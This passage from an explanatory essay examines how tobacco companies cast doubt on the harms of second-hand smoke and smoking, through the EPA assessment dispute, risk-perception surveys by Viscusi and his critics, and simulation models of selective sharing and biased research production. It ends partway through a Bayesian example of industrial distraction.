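The EPA received 107 submissions on its draft assessment, and 69 of them called its conclusions invalid. People affiliated with the industry wrote 49 of those 69, often relying on articles from conference proceedings that no independent scientist had reviewed. But Bero accepts that some of the criticisms were valid. The agency improved the report in response, and its scientific advisers approved the final version.

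One objection was that the EPA reported a 90 per cent confidence interval for its estimate of 1.19, when most epidemiologists use 95 per cent. The 90 per cent interval, from 1.04 to 1.35, made the result look firmer, and the choice invited suspicion. But the 95 per cent interval, calculated from the same figures, is about 1.02 to 1.39, which still excludes 1, though only just.

Tobacco companies and growers sued, and in July 1998 William Osteen, a federal judge in North Carolina, threw out the findings on lung cancer in the EPA's assessment. He ruled that the agency had failed to consult industry representatives as the law required. He also found that it had committed to a conclusion before doing the research, and had chosen studies and changed its statistical standards to fit. The epidemiologist James Enstrom quotes the ruling in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*. His own 2003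 study, which the Center for Indoor Air Research partly funded, had found little harm from second-hand smoke and drawn fierce criticism, so he was a party to the wider dispute.

In December 2002 a federal appeals court set Osteen's decision aside. It held that the assessment was a report that imposed no rules on anyone, so the companies had no right to challenge it in court. The judges did not rule on Osteen's criticisms of the EPA's science. By then, other reviews had reached the same conclusion as the EPA. California's environmental agency had published a broader review in 1997 that also covered heart disease and addressed the industry's objections to the EPA's assessment.

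### "Sound science" and a threshold of 2

Philip Morris also tried to change what counted as evidence. *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) used company documents to show that Philip Morris recruited other industries through lawyers and public relations firms, which hid its own part in the campaign. One result was The Advancement for Sound Science Coalition, which looked like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. The coalition complained about "junk science" on other environmental toxins as well as smoke.

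In Europe, Philip Morris promoted "good epidemiological practices", a set of standards that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first drafted. Philip Morris's version added that policymakers should disregard relative risks below 2. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) links the company to seminars on these standards in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. A particular target was the European lung cancer study then under way. Under Philip Morris's standard, policymakers would have disregarded its results, which were relative risks of 1.16 and 1.17.

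A relative-risk threshold of 2 is partly justified. Confounding and faulty memories can easily produce a relative risk of 1.2, so a single study with that result deserves suspicion. Above 2, an exposed person's illness is more likely than not to be due to the exposure, which matters to a court deciding one person's claim. But a regulator has to consider everyone who is exposed. Applying the threshold would have meant dismissing the link between third-generation contraceptive pills and blood clots, which had a relative risk of 1.9. It would also mean ignoring chemical and animal evidence, which can make a small increase more believable.

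The European Union had issued no resolution on the standards by late 2000. The campaign did better in the United States. Congress passed a law in 1998 giving the public access to data from federally funded studies, and another in 2000 setting standards for the quality of government information. Openness about data is a reasonable aim, but neither law applied to research that companies paid for.

Other companies worked through think tanks. *IEA*, a page on the industry-monitoring website Tobacco Tactics, describes how R. J. Reynolds supported *What Risk?*, a 1997 book edited by Roger Bate of Britain's Institute of Economic Affairs. According to a Reynolds report, the contributors would be well-known scientists "without any previous connections to the industry". An advertisement said the book cast doubt on the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Some contributors may have sincerely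 held that view, but readers who thought they were a disinterested group did not know who had helped bring them together.

The doubts also reached newspaper readers. Bero reports that in a sample of 180 North American newspaper articles on second-hand smoke research, published between 1981 and 1995, 66 per cent left the impression that the science was still controversial. Tobacco industry officials appeared in 52 per cent of the articles, more often than independent scientists did. The argument continued after the campaign. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* reports that an organisation funded by the foundation, which Philip Morris International set up, opposed a ban on smoking in cars in New Zealand by telling a parliamentary committee that studies had not proved second-hand smoke caused disease.

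### Milk, biscuits and second-hand smoke

In 1996 Philip Morris made its case to the European public in full-page newspaper advertisements in nine countries. In the Italian version, *Il fumo indiretto*, the company asked whether people were losing their sense of proportion. It listed everyday activities with the relative risk that a published study had reported for each.

| Everyday activity | Reported relative risk | Disease or outcome |
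|---|---|---|
| Diet very high in saturated fat | 6.14 | Lung cancer |
| Non-vegetarian diet, compared with vegetarian | 3.08 | Heart disease |
| Cooking often with rapeseed oil | 2.80 | Lung cancer |
| One or two glasses of whole milk a day | 1.62 | Lung cancer |
| One biscuit a day | 1.49 | Heart disease |
| Drinking chlorinated water | 1.38 | Rectal cancer |
| Eating pepper often | 1.30 | Death from any cause |
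| Second-hand smoke | 1.19 | Lung cancer |
| Diet rich in vegetables | 0.37 | Lung cancer |
| Diet rich in fruit | 0.31 | Lung cancer |

The company argued that since no one was campaigning to make people give up a daily biscuit, there was no good reason to campaign against second-hand smoke. It also quoted the US National Cancer Institute as saying that relative risks below 2 are small and usually hard to interpret.

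Much of this was accurate. The advertisement gave a reference for each figure, 1.19 was the EPA's own estimate, and the caution about small relative risks is standard advice. Philip Morris also acknowledged that smoking was a risk factor for some diseases, which it had long avoided saying, and fairly pointed out that newspapers report many weak associations that later research does not confirm.

The ranking was misleading because it treated all the numbers as equally reliable. The EPA's figure summarised a series of studies of the same question, while most of the others came from a single paper. Researchers had good reason to think that burning tobacco could cause lung cancer, but little reason to think that milk could. In The Irish Times' *What the doctors say about smoke*, the Dublin public health specialist Emer Shelley said that people who eat the most fat are much more likely to smoke.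 She said Philip Morris raised confounding as an objection to the smoke figure but ignored it for the others.

The biscuit was a poor choice of absurd example, because a relative risk of 1.49 from a food that millions of people ate turned out to be a good reason for regulation. The paper behind it, published in *The Lancet* in 1993, was about trans fats, the industrially hardened fats then common in biscuits and margarine, and found more heart disease among women who ate more of them. Later research supported that finding, and both the United States and the European Union have since restricted trans fats.

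The table also compared different diseases, and for second-hand smoke it listed only lung cancer, which is rare in non-smokers. With Burney's rate of 7 deaths per 100,000 non-smokers a year, a relative risk of 1.19 adds about 1.3 deaths per 100,000. Heart disease is much more common, so the same percentage increase would kill far more people, but the advertisement did not mention the link between smoke and heart disease. It also left out asthma, bronchitis and ear infections in children. Luke Clancy, a Dublin chest physician, objected that the company's information pack omitted such illnesses too.

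The table also left out how many people were exposed and whether they had a choice. Bernadette Herity, a professor of public health in Dublin, pointed out that people can refuse a biscuit but cannot avoid other people's smoke. Her point does not change the measured risk, but it helps explain why someone who knew all the figures might still object more to the smoke, as the research on dread and fairness would predict.

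France's National Union of Biscuitmakers sued the advertising agency. Dejevsky reports in *Smoking ads take the biscuit* that the judge banned the advertisements in France and awarded token damages of one franc. The biscuit makers were defending their product's reputation, so the judgment is weak evidence of how dangerous second-hand smoke is.

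## Do smokers overestimate the danger, as studies used by the industry said?

When sick smokers sued, cigarette companies argued in court that people overestimated the danger of smoking itself, not just of second-hand smoke. A jury might have less sympathy for a smoker who had known the danger, or had even thought it worse than it was.

According to a legal opinion on tobacco lawsuits published by the Norwegian government, American courts applying this defence traditionally awarded nothing to people who understood a risk and chose to take it. Most now treat that choice as partial fault, which can reduce the damages rather than rule them out.

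This defence was hard to reconcile with the companies' public position. In the 1980s they still denied that anyone had proved smoking caused disease, while their lawyers gathered evidence that the public was convinced it did.

### Viscusi's surveys

The best-known evidence came from W. Kip Viscusi, an American economist who studies how people respond to risk. In 1990 he published an analysis of a national telephone survey that asked 3,119 people aged 16 or over how many of 100 cigarette smokers would get lung cancer "because they smoke". The average answer was 43. Viscusi put the scientific estimate at between 6 and 13 in *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, his 2005 testimony for the tobacco companies in the federal case. He concluded that smokers and non-smokers both greatly overestimate the danger. Smokers' answers were a few points lower than non-smokers', but still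 several times the scientific figure.

He also found that people who gave higher estimates were less likely to smoke. If the estimates influence behaviour, accurate information might increase smoking by making people less afraid.

The testimony also covers who paid for Viscusi's data. Several law firms commissioned the original survey in 1985, and its first page was marked "In Anticipation of Litigation". Viscusi came across it after a lawyer from Jones Day asked for his advice on hazard warnings in 1986 or 1987. The industry paid him to check the results, and he then used the data in his own research without payment. He ran another survey in North Carolina, without the industry's knowledge or support, to see whether he could repeat the result. The industry paid for two later surveys, one of which he directed for the companies' defence against a lawsuit by Massachusetts.

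| Survey | Who paid | Average guess for lung cancer, per 100 smokers | Average guess for all deaths caused by smoking, per 100 smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, national | Law firms preparing for lawsuits | 43 | Not asked |
| 1991, North Carolina | Viscusi's own survey, no industry support | 38 | 54 |
| 1997, national | Tobacco industry | 47 | 50 |
| 1998, Massachusetts | Tobacco industry | 48 | 54 |
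| Scientific estimate used by Viscusi | | 6–13 | 18–36 |

A Philip Morris affiliate also paid for the fieldwork of a survey in Spain that Viscusi worked on with Spanish colleagues. Viscusi testified that neither the industry nor its law firms had ever funded his articles or books, or tried to control what he wrote. That may be true of the writing, but the industry and its law firms paid for much of the data.

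The funding does not explain the high estimates, however, because researchers with no tie to the industry got similar or higher ones. Viscusi's own survey had the lowest average for lung cancer, though it was small and took place in the country's leading tobacco-growing state. In a 1999 survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, people aged 14 to 22 guessed that about 56 smokers in 100 would get lung cancer. Neil Weinstein, a psychologist who testified for the government, agreed at the trial that averages between 40 and 60 were normal for this kind of question. The two sides mostly disagreed about what the answers meant.

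### Which smokers, and which deaths

Whether people overestimate the danger depends partly on which scientific estimate their guesses are compared with. Viscusi compares the public's guess of 50 to 54 smoking deaths per 100 smokers with an estimate of 18 to 36. But *Written Direct Examination of Neil Weinstein, Ph.D* cites a study that estimated 50 deaths per 100, half of them before the age of 70, which would make the public's guess about right.

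The two figures probably describe different smokers. The higher one fits people who never quit, since smoking kills a smaller share of those who smoke little or stop early. Viscusi did not specify which kind of smoker he was asking about, and Weinstein thinks most people imagine a heavy smoker. If he is right, Viscusi should have compared people's guesses with the risk for heavy, lifelong smokers.

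The same problem affects estimates of how much life smokers lose. In Regulation's *New Cigarette Paternalism* (2002), Viscusi reported that men thought smoking shortened a man's life by 10.1 years and women thought it shortened a woman's by 14.8, compared with a scientific estimate of six to eight. In testimony three years later, he used a lower range of 3.6 to 7.2 years. But the long-running study of British doctors had reported in 2004 that men who kept smoking died about ten years younger than non-smokers. So the men's guess was close for lifelong smokers, although the women's still looks too high.

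The public's estimate of lung cancer risk, 43 in 100, is too high even for people who keep smoking. Richard Peto and colleagues calculated in 2000 that about 16 in 100 British men who continued to smoke would die of the disease by age 75, which is above Viscusi's range.

Viscusi's surveys also suggest that people overestimate the risk of lung cancer so much because they use it to stand for all the harm smoking does. In 1997, respondents guessed that 47 in 100 smokers would get lung cancer and that 50 would die of all smoking-related illnesses. Those guesses leave little room for deaths from heart disease, emphysema or stroke, yet on Viscusi's own scientific figures lung cancer accounts for only about a third of smoking deaths.

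Weinstein's evidence fits this explanation. In a second Annenberg survey, of 3,506 people in 1999 and 2000, interviewers asked which illnesses smoking can cause and kept prompting until people ran out of answers. The average person could name two. Lung cancer was named by 87 per cent, heart disease by 21 per cent and stroke by fewer than 2 per cent. So someone can overestimate the risk of lung cancer without knowing about most of the harm smoking does.

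### How wording changes the estimate

Asking people about only one outcome tends to raise their estimate of it. *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* points out that if researchers asked some people how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer and others how many would not, the two average answers would probably add up to more than 100.

Interviewers for the second Annenberg survey first asked how many of 100 smokers would die of lung cancer. The average answer was 48 among adults and 60 among people aged 14 to 22. They then reminded people that all 100 would die of something, and asked them to divide the deaths among car accidents, heart disease, stroke, lung cancer and all other causes. The estimates for lung cancer fell to 23 and 28. Weinstein concluded that people had no firm belief about the number, because a firm estimate would not halve when the wording changed.

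Viscusi had some good objections to this test. The interviewers asked people to "think again", which implied that their first answer was wrong. They randomized the order of the first three causes but always put lung cancer fourth, and by then some people had already assigned most or all of their 100 deaths. He showed that the other causes got more deaths when they came earlier in the list. Even so, the average for lung cancer was about 26, still well above the scientific estimate.

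He also argued that people had only moved deaths from lung cancer to other smoking-related diseases, so their estimate of the total harm had not fallen. That does not follow, because the second question asked what smokers would die of, not which deaths smoking would cause, and many non-smokers also die of heart disease and strokes. The true effect of the wording probably lies between the two sides' accounts, since one question raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

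The phrase "because they smoke" may also confuse people. Someone who thinks that smoking and polluted air together caused a tumour may not know whether to count it. This matters little for lung cancer, because if smoking multiplies the risk by 15, then 14 of every 15 cases among smokers would not have happened without it. For heart disease, where smoking might only double the risk, half of the cases would have happened anyway, so people could reasonably give very different answers to a question about all smoking deaths.

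Weinstein also argued that many people answer "50" when they mean they have no idea. In some surveys as many as 37 per cent gave that answer. But these answers alone can't have produced the high average. Even if 37 per cent of people in the 1985 survey had said 50, everyone else's average would still have been about 39.

His evidence about how well people understand percentages is more worrying. In a study of 463 people, most of whom had been to college, 19 per cent of all participants and 40 per cent of the smokers could not say how many people out of 100 would get a disease if the chance was 10 per cent.

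Viscusi replied that uninformed guesses would vary at random from survey to survey, whereas his averages stayed between 38 and 48. But uninformed guesses can also produce stable averages. If people who are unsure tend to pick numbers near the middle of the scale, every survey that asks the same question will get a similarly high answer.

The evidence Weinstein preferred had a similar weakness. In the telephone survey by Cummings and colleagues, half of smokers either agreed that only about 1 smoker in 10 dies of smoking or said they didn't know. Weinstein took this to suggest that the typical smoker put the risk at about 10 per cent. But people often agree with a statement an interviewer reads out, and the half includes those who didn't know. We can't tell from these answers what figure smokers had in mind, though many were clearly unsure.

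### Absolute and relative risk

People can overestimate a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer and still underestimate how much smoking increases it. Suppose someone thinks 400 in 1,000 smokers and 80 in 1,000 non-smokers get the disease. Both figures are far too high, but they imply a relative risk of only 5. If the true figures were 100 and 6, the relative risk would be nearly 17.

Smokers seem to underestimate how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. The US National Cancer Institute's Health Information National Trends Survey asked smokers how an average smoker's risk of lung cancer compared with a non-smoker's. Their mean answer was 7 times as high. Weinstein compared this with figures from a large American Cancer Society study, which were 12 times for women and 22 times for men.

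*Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (2017), by Jon Krosnick and six colleagues, tested the idea in three surveys. The first, in 2000, was a telephone survey of current and former smokers. The second, in 2006, used volunteers who filled in internet questionnaires for rewards, and the third, in 2009, sampled the whole adult population. The researchers asked people to imagine 1,000 adults who had never smoked and 1,000 who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20, and to say how many in each group would get lung cancer. They divided the answer for smokers by the answer for never-smokers to get the perceived relative risk. They subtracted the answer for never-smokers from the answer for smokers to get the perceived attributable risk, which is the number of extra cases due to smoking.

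Most current smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked considerably underestimated the relative risk. People who thought it was higher were less likely to have taken up smoking, and smokers who thought it was higher were more likely to have quit. These links were stronger among people who were sure of their answers. People's estimates of absolute and attributable risk showed no such pattern, which conflicts with Viscusi's finding that estimates of absolute risk predict whether people smoke. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that people naturally think about smoking in terms of relative risk, and that campaigns should tell people what that risk is.

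Their questions were clearer than Viscusi's because they specified how much people smoked and for how long. The correct answer was also lower, at about 30 deaths per 1,000, because someone who smokes for only 20 years has a much lower risk than a lifelong smoker. Respondents who missed the 20-year limit would have guessed too high.

Some of the apparent underestimate may come from the difficulty of guessing small numbers. Krosnick and colleagues expected people to overestimate the risks of both smokers and non-smokers, so that the errors would largely cancel out when the researchers divided one estimate by the other. But people tend to overestimate rare causes of death more than common ones, as Lichtenstein and colleagues found in the 1970s. Only a few non-smokers in 1,000 get lung cancer, so someone who doesn't know and guesses 50 is too high by a factor of about ten, which cuts the relative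 risk calculated from their answers by the same factor.

The surveys also cannot show that beliefs about relative risk make people quit. Former smokers may raise their estimates after stopping, and current smokers may lower theirs to feel better about continuing. To find out whether the beliefs affect quitting, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen smokers the relative risk and see whether more of them quit than smokers who were not told.

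### The average smoker and oneself

Viscusi asked only about smokers in general. A smoker can accept that cigarettes kill many people and still expect not to be one of them. Psychologists call this tendency to think oneself safer than one's peers optimism bias.

Weinstein and colleagues examined this in a 2005 analysis of a National Cancer Institute survey of 6,369 people. Smokers thought their own risk of lung cancer was lower than the average smoker's, which can be true of one smoker but not of smokers on average. In the same survey, 52 per cent of smokers believed that exercise could undo most of the effects of smoking, and 28 per cent believed that vitamins could. These beliefs help explain how someone could give a high estimate of the risk to 100 imaginary smokers without feeling in much danger themselves.

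Slovic (1998) had already argued, in *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, that Viscusi's question also left out how bad the diseases are, how harm builds up over thousands of cigarettes, and how hard it is to stop. To show that probability alone is a poor measure of risk, he cited a survey by Lennart Sjöberg in which people rated the risk of catching a cold higher than that of AIDS, because colds are more likely.

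Slovic also surveyed students at a high school in a small Oregon town. Nearly all of them, smokers included, agreed that smoking a pack a day would eventually harm a person. But about a third of the 50 heavier smokers thought there was no risk at all in the first few years, and about 40 per cent thought the very next cigarette would probably do no harm. Non-smokers were much less likely to agree with either statement.

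The sample was only 50 smokers, so a result of one-third could easily be off by 13 percentage points. The statement about the next cigarette is also nearly true. A pack a day for 40 years comes to about 300,000 cigarettes, and if half of such smokers die from smoking, each cigarette carries roughly a 1 in 600,000 chance of death. The mistake is to conclude that smoking many cigarettes is harmless because each one nearly is.

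Other surveys found less complacency than Slovic's. Viscusi noted that in the first Annenberg survey, 84 per cent of young smokers agreed that people their age could damage their lungs by smoking for just a few years. In a 2001 survey by Weinstein and Slovic, 92 per cent of teenagers disagreed that smoking one or two cigarettes a day is safe.

There is better evidence that young smokers misjudge how easily they will stop, because researchers have compared their predictions with what happened. Slovic cites a long-running University of Michigan study of high school seniors. Of those who smoked a pack a day or more, 32 per cent expected not to be smoking in five years, but only 13 per cent had quit five or six years later. Among those who had smoked one to five cigarettes a day, 48 per cent were smoking more by then.

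Smokers' mistaken expectations about quitting matter more for the companies' defence than their lung cancer estimates do. The risks Viscusi asked about mostly fall on people who smoke for decades. A teenager who knows those risks exactly, but wrongly expects to stop at 22, has not knowingly accepted them.

### The experts in court

Viscusi, Weinstein and Slovic all testified in the government's fraud case against the tobacco companies. The table lists their main claims, with Slovic's as Viscusi described them in his reply.

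| | Viscusi, for the companies | Weinstein, for the government | Slovic, for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people know | They overestimate the risk, whatever their age or education | They know smoking is harmful, but little about the diseases or how much more likely it makes them | Smokers' feelings about cigarettes influence their decisions as well as reasoning |
| Young people | They give higher estimates than adults | They know less than adults about the diseases | They think they can smoke for a while before the risk begins |
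| Giving up | Nearly everyone knows it can be hard | Smokers overestimate their chance of succeeding next time | Many smokers regret having started |

Each side found real weaknesses in the other's evidence. Weinstein had testified that adolescents tend to rate smoking as less risky than older people do, and cited a 1995 study. Viscusi pointed out that its researchers had asked parents about the risk to their children, and children about the risk to themselves. Parents worry about their children, so the study did not compare how adults and teenagers see the same danger. In the Annenberg surveys, young people usually gave higher estimates than older people did.

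He also used the affect heuristic to argue against Slovic. If good feelings about cigarettes lead people to play down the risk, surveys should find those feelings, but people in Slovic's own experiments rated cigarettes the riskiest item on the list. This is a fair objection to the idea that the general public feels good about smoking, but it is weaker when applied to smokers. In the second Annenberg survey, about 35 per cent of adult smokers described their first image of smoking as good.

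Viscusi's evidence that smokers did not lack information came partly from a large American trial called COMMIT. Communities that received years of anti-smoking programmes, including health information, saw no improvement in quitting among heavy smokers. This suggests that information alone does little for people who are already addicted, but it does not show that they understood the danger when they started.

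The timing of Viscusi's surveys limits them in the same way. The earliest dates from 1985, but many of the people suing tobacco companies had started smoking decades earlier. Weinstein argued that high awareness in recent surveys overstates what those smokers knew when they started, and polls from the 1950s and 1960s support him.

Both sides paid their experts. Viscusi had received just under $85,000 for the case, not counting his last weeks of preparation, and had testified for the same companies at about eight trials, though he said plaintiffs had hired him in most of his cases. The government paid Weinstein $275 an hour and later $300. *Day 200 rational decision to smoke again* (2014), a critical blog's account of a trial in Quebec, reports that Viscusi was still defending the industry nine years later and called Slovic's survey approach "thoroughly dishonest".

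Judge Gladys Kessler, who ruled against the tobacco companies in 2006, sided with the government's experts on what young people understand about smoking. She wrote that when most of them decide whether to smoke, they have "a very inadequate understanding of the medical consequences, physical pain, and emotional suffering" involved, and of how unlikely they are to be able to stop. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Studies of Smokers Cited in Recent Tobacco Ruling* quotes this passage and says that she relied partly on the center's 2000 survey.

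That finding is compatible with Viscusi's numbers, since a teenager can guess that 60 in 100 smokers will die of lung cancer and still know little about the disease or addiction. But it undermines the conclusion the companies drew from those numbers, that people who chose to smoke knew what they were choosing.

### Arguments that left health out

Between 1979 and 1989, the companies also paid for the Social Costs/Social Values project, which recruited social scientists to make a case for smoking without discussing health. Anne Landman and colleagues, who reconstructed the project from internal documents in 2008, describe it as a response to growing complaints that smokers impose costs on everyone else and that their smoke harms other people. The academics spread their arguments without fully acknowledging their links with the industry.

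Such arguments were useful to the industry because medical research could not refute them. Someone who accepts every finding about lung cancer can still believe that adults should be free to smoke, or that cigarette taxes cover the cost of treating smokers. Many people have held these views without anyone paying them. But readers who thought the academics were independent could not take the industry's interest into account when judging their arguments.

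In 1988 the Surgeon General concluded that nicotine was addictive, which made it harder to describe smoking as a free choice. According to Landman and colleagues, the industry responded by backing a group called Associates for Research in the Science of Enjoyment. Its members toured the world promoting the relaxing effects of legal pleasures, including tobacco, without mentioning who was paying them.

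## How can a sponsor mislead people without faking any results?

Many of the studies that the cigarette companies paid for or publicised were honest, and some came from scientists with no ties to the industry. A sponsor can mislead people with honest studies by influencing which ones scientists carry out and which ones the public hears about. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how this could work, partly because nobody can observe what people would have believed without the companies' campaign. In a simulation, researchers can remove the propagandist and see what changes.

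### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates scientists choosing between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. The scientists know that option A works half the time. Option B is slightly better, working 55 per cent of the time in a typical version of the model, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. In the tobacco case, preferring B corresponds to accepting that smoking causes cancer.

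Each scientist starts with a random credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it a set number of times, say ten, and share the result with their contacts. Those who favour A use A, which gives them no evidence about B. All of them then revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a rational person should change a belief after seeing new evidence.

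The rule is easiest to follow with odds. The odds on B are the probability that it is better divided by the probability that it is worse. After each study, Bayes' rule multiplies them by

(0.55/0.45)^(successes − failures).

So only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Four successes and six failures multiply the odds by (0.55/0.45)^(4−6), or about 0.67, which lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.4.

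Results like that are common even though B is better. About 26 per cent of ten-trial studies of B have four or fewer successes, about 23 per cent have five, and only half favour B with six or more. But the average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so scientists who see enough results usually learn that B is better.

The simulation also includes policy makers, who do no experiments and listen to some or all of the scientists. They begin sceptical, with credences below 0.5. A propagandist sees every scientist's results, can write to every policy maker, and wants them all to prefer A.

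### Selective sharing

In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. In their simulation, a propagandist shows policy makers every real result that favours one option and none that favours the other. The policy makers still hear from their own scientists.

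With the propagandist, the policy makers often became almost certain that B was worse while the scientists became almost certain that it was better. Otherwise, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

Suppose that 20 scientists each test B with ten trials. About five of the studies will favour A by chance, and those five will average about three more failures than successes. The propagandist can pass on about 16 surplus failures to a policy maker each round. If the policy maker also consults ten of the scientists, they supply only about ten surplus successes. Together, these results cut the policy maker's odds on B by about 70 per cent every round. The policy maker would have to consult at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average.

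Part of the propagandist's advantage comes from double counting, because a policy maker may hear the same misleading result from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the pattern was similar but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who consulted many scientists. In the example above, consulting nine of the 20 would then be enough. Checking whether two articles describe the same study is therefore a good defence.

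How easily the propagandist succeeds also depends on the science:

- **Size of the effect.** If B works 60 per cent of the time, the chance that a ten-trial study favours A falls from 26 to 17 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is only 5 per cent. The propagandist then has little to share.
- **Size of the studies.** With 100 trials per study, about 13 per cent of studies favour A. The surplus failures in them come to about 16 a round, as before, but an average study now has ten surplus successes instead of one. A policy maker needs to consult only two scientists to outweigh the propagandist.
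- **Number of scientists.** More scientists may not help. With 50 of them, the propagandist could pass on about 40 surplus failures a round, while a policy maker who still consulted ten would receive no more good evidence than before.

By this reasoning, selective sharing should have worked much better for second-hand smoke than for smoking. Smokers had roughly ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer, so a reasonably large study was very unlikely to miss the link. Second-hand smoke raises a non-smoker's risk by perhaps 20 to 40 percent, so many sound studies would miss the link by chance.

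A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist. Earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggested that scientists who share results with fewer colleagues take longer to agree but are more likely to be right, because a run of bad luck is less likely to persuade everyone at once. Weatherall and colleagues found that this delay can harm the public when the propagandist's evidence outweighs the scientists'. These findings are weak support for advice about how scientists should communicate, since *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) reports that Zollman's result does not hold when the success rates or the size of the community change.

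### Biased production

A sponsor can also pay for its own studies and publish only those that suit it. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. In their simulation, the propagandist tests B as an honest scientist would, then publishes only the studies in which B did badly. R. J. Reynolds did something similar when it left much of its chemists' data on carcinogens unpublished.

A propagandist does best by splitting the work into the smallest possible studies. The table shows what 50 trials of B would yield on average if B works 55 per cent of the time.

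| Division of the 50 trials | Chance that each study favours A | Average surplus of failures in the published studies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 studies of 1 trial | 45% | 22.5 |
| 10 studies of 5 trials | 41% | 7.1 |
| 5 studies of 10 trials | 26% | 4.0 |
| 1 study of 50 trials | 20% | 1.0 |

The 50 trials contain, on average, five more successes than failures, so a full report would favour B. With one large study, the propagandist must publish the successes along with the failures or publish nothing, but with studies of one trial each, they can discard every success.

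Suppose policy makers also hear from ten scientists who each run ten trials of B, which together produce about ten more successes than failures each round. A propagandist who published only the studies favouring A would outweigh that evidence by running fifty one-trial studies, but not by running ten five-trial studies. A propagandist who could afford 1,000 trials would have about 450 failures to publish as separate studies, but a single study of that size would have less than one chance in a thousand of favouring A.

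In reality, few people would take a study of one patient seriously. A careful reader might also notice that the published results were implausibly bad. Even if B worked only 45 per cent of the time, the chance of 22 failures in a row would be about one in 500,000. The simulated policy makers can't become suspicious, because they consider only two possible success rates, 55 and 45 per cent. A real sponsor would probably do better with studies that were small but large enough to be taken seriously.

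More scientists always help policy makers resist biased production, because the propagandist doesn't use the scientists' results with that strategy. Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often the better strategy for a sponsor, especially when many scientists are working on a hard problem with small studies. Selective sharing costs little, never produces unwelcome results, and is harder to detect. Company-funded research can also lose its value when people learn who paid for it, as the 16 Cities Study did in court.

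Weatherall and colleagues trace part of the problem to how universities and funders reward scientists. Researchers benefit from publishing often and finding positive results, so many run small studies, which are more likely to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues suggest giving more credit for large studies, including those that find no effect, and having scientists combine small studies before publishing them. That would leave a propagandist fewer misleading results to choose from.

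### Journalists who give both sides equal space

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) inspired the simulation, argue that the tobacco industry used the rule to demand coverage of favorable research.

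Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy makers' only source of news. In each round, the journalist reported one randomly chosen result that favoured B and one that favoured A. If one side had no new result in its favour, the journalist reused that side's result from the previous round. Weatherall and colleagues compared this journalist with one who reported two results chosen at random and one who reported everything.

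Balanced reporting never made the policy makers' beliefs more accurate than the alternatives did, and often made them much less accurate. Their beliefs still moved towards the truth, but more slowly, because the results favouring B were only slightly stronger than those favouring A. With ten trials per study, results that favour B have on average about 3.6 more successes than failures, and those that favour A have about 3.0 more failures than successes. Reporting one of each therefore gives a surplus of about half a success, compared with two for a pair of results chosen at random and 20 for all the results from 20 scientists.

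A policy maker who starts out 25% confident that B is better needs a surplus of about 5.5 successes to become 50% confident. That takes about ten rounds of balanced reporting, three rounds of random reporting, or one round of full reporting.

Real journalists, unlike the simulated one, can tell readers how many scientists are on each side. Balanced coverage misleads only if it leaves that out. But the sample of articles Bero described shows that newspapers often left readers with the wrong impression about second-hand smoke.

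### Industrial distraction

A sponsor can sometimes divert attention from its product with accurate and complete research. Lung cancer has causes other than smoking, and the American cancer researcher Wilhelm Hueper had convincing evidence that asbestos was one of them. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee publicised his work. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) use the title phrase to mean funding or sharing sound research to draw attention away from the sponsor's part in a harm.

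The tobacco industry also promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and early marriage as causes of lung disease. When second-hand smoke became an issue, the Tobacco Institute published a pamphlet in 1986 that listed other possible causes of illness in smokers' spouses. The list included microorganisms, pesticides, household chemicals, formaldehyde and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes. The industry's Center for Indoor Air Research later paid for many studies of other indoor pollutants.

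This directed people's fear towards other hazards, some of which people had feared too little. Kasperson and colleagues named radon as one that caused too little public concern. Publicity about radon could therefore bring fear of it closer to the measured risk while making people worry less about tobacco.

To show why a rational person might respond this way, O'Connor and Freeborn use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which funded research on exercise through the Global Energy Balance Network and promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.6 that sugary drinks cause obesity to rise and 0.4 that lack of exercise does. The chance of a rise is 0.1 if neither is a cause, 0.8 if one is, and 0.9 if both are. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following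 table.

| Drinks are a cause | Lack of exercise is a cause | Starting probability | Chance of a rise in obesity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| No | No | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

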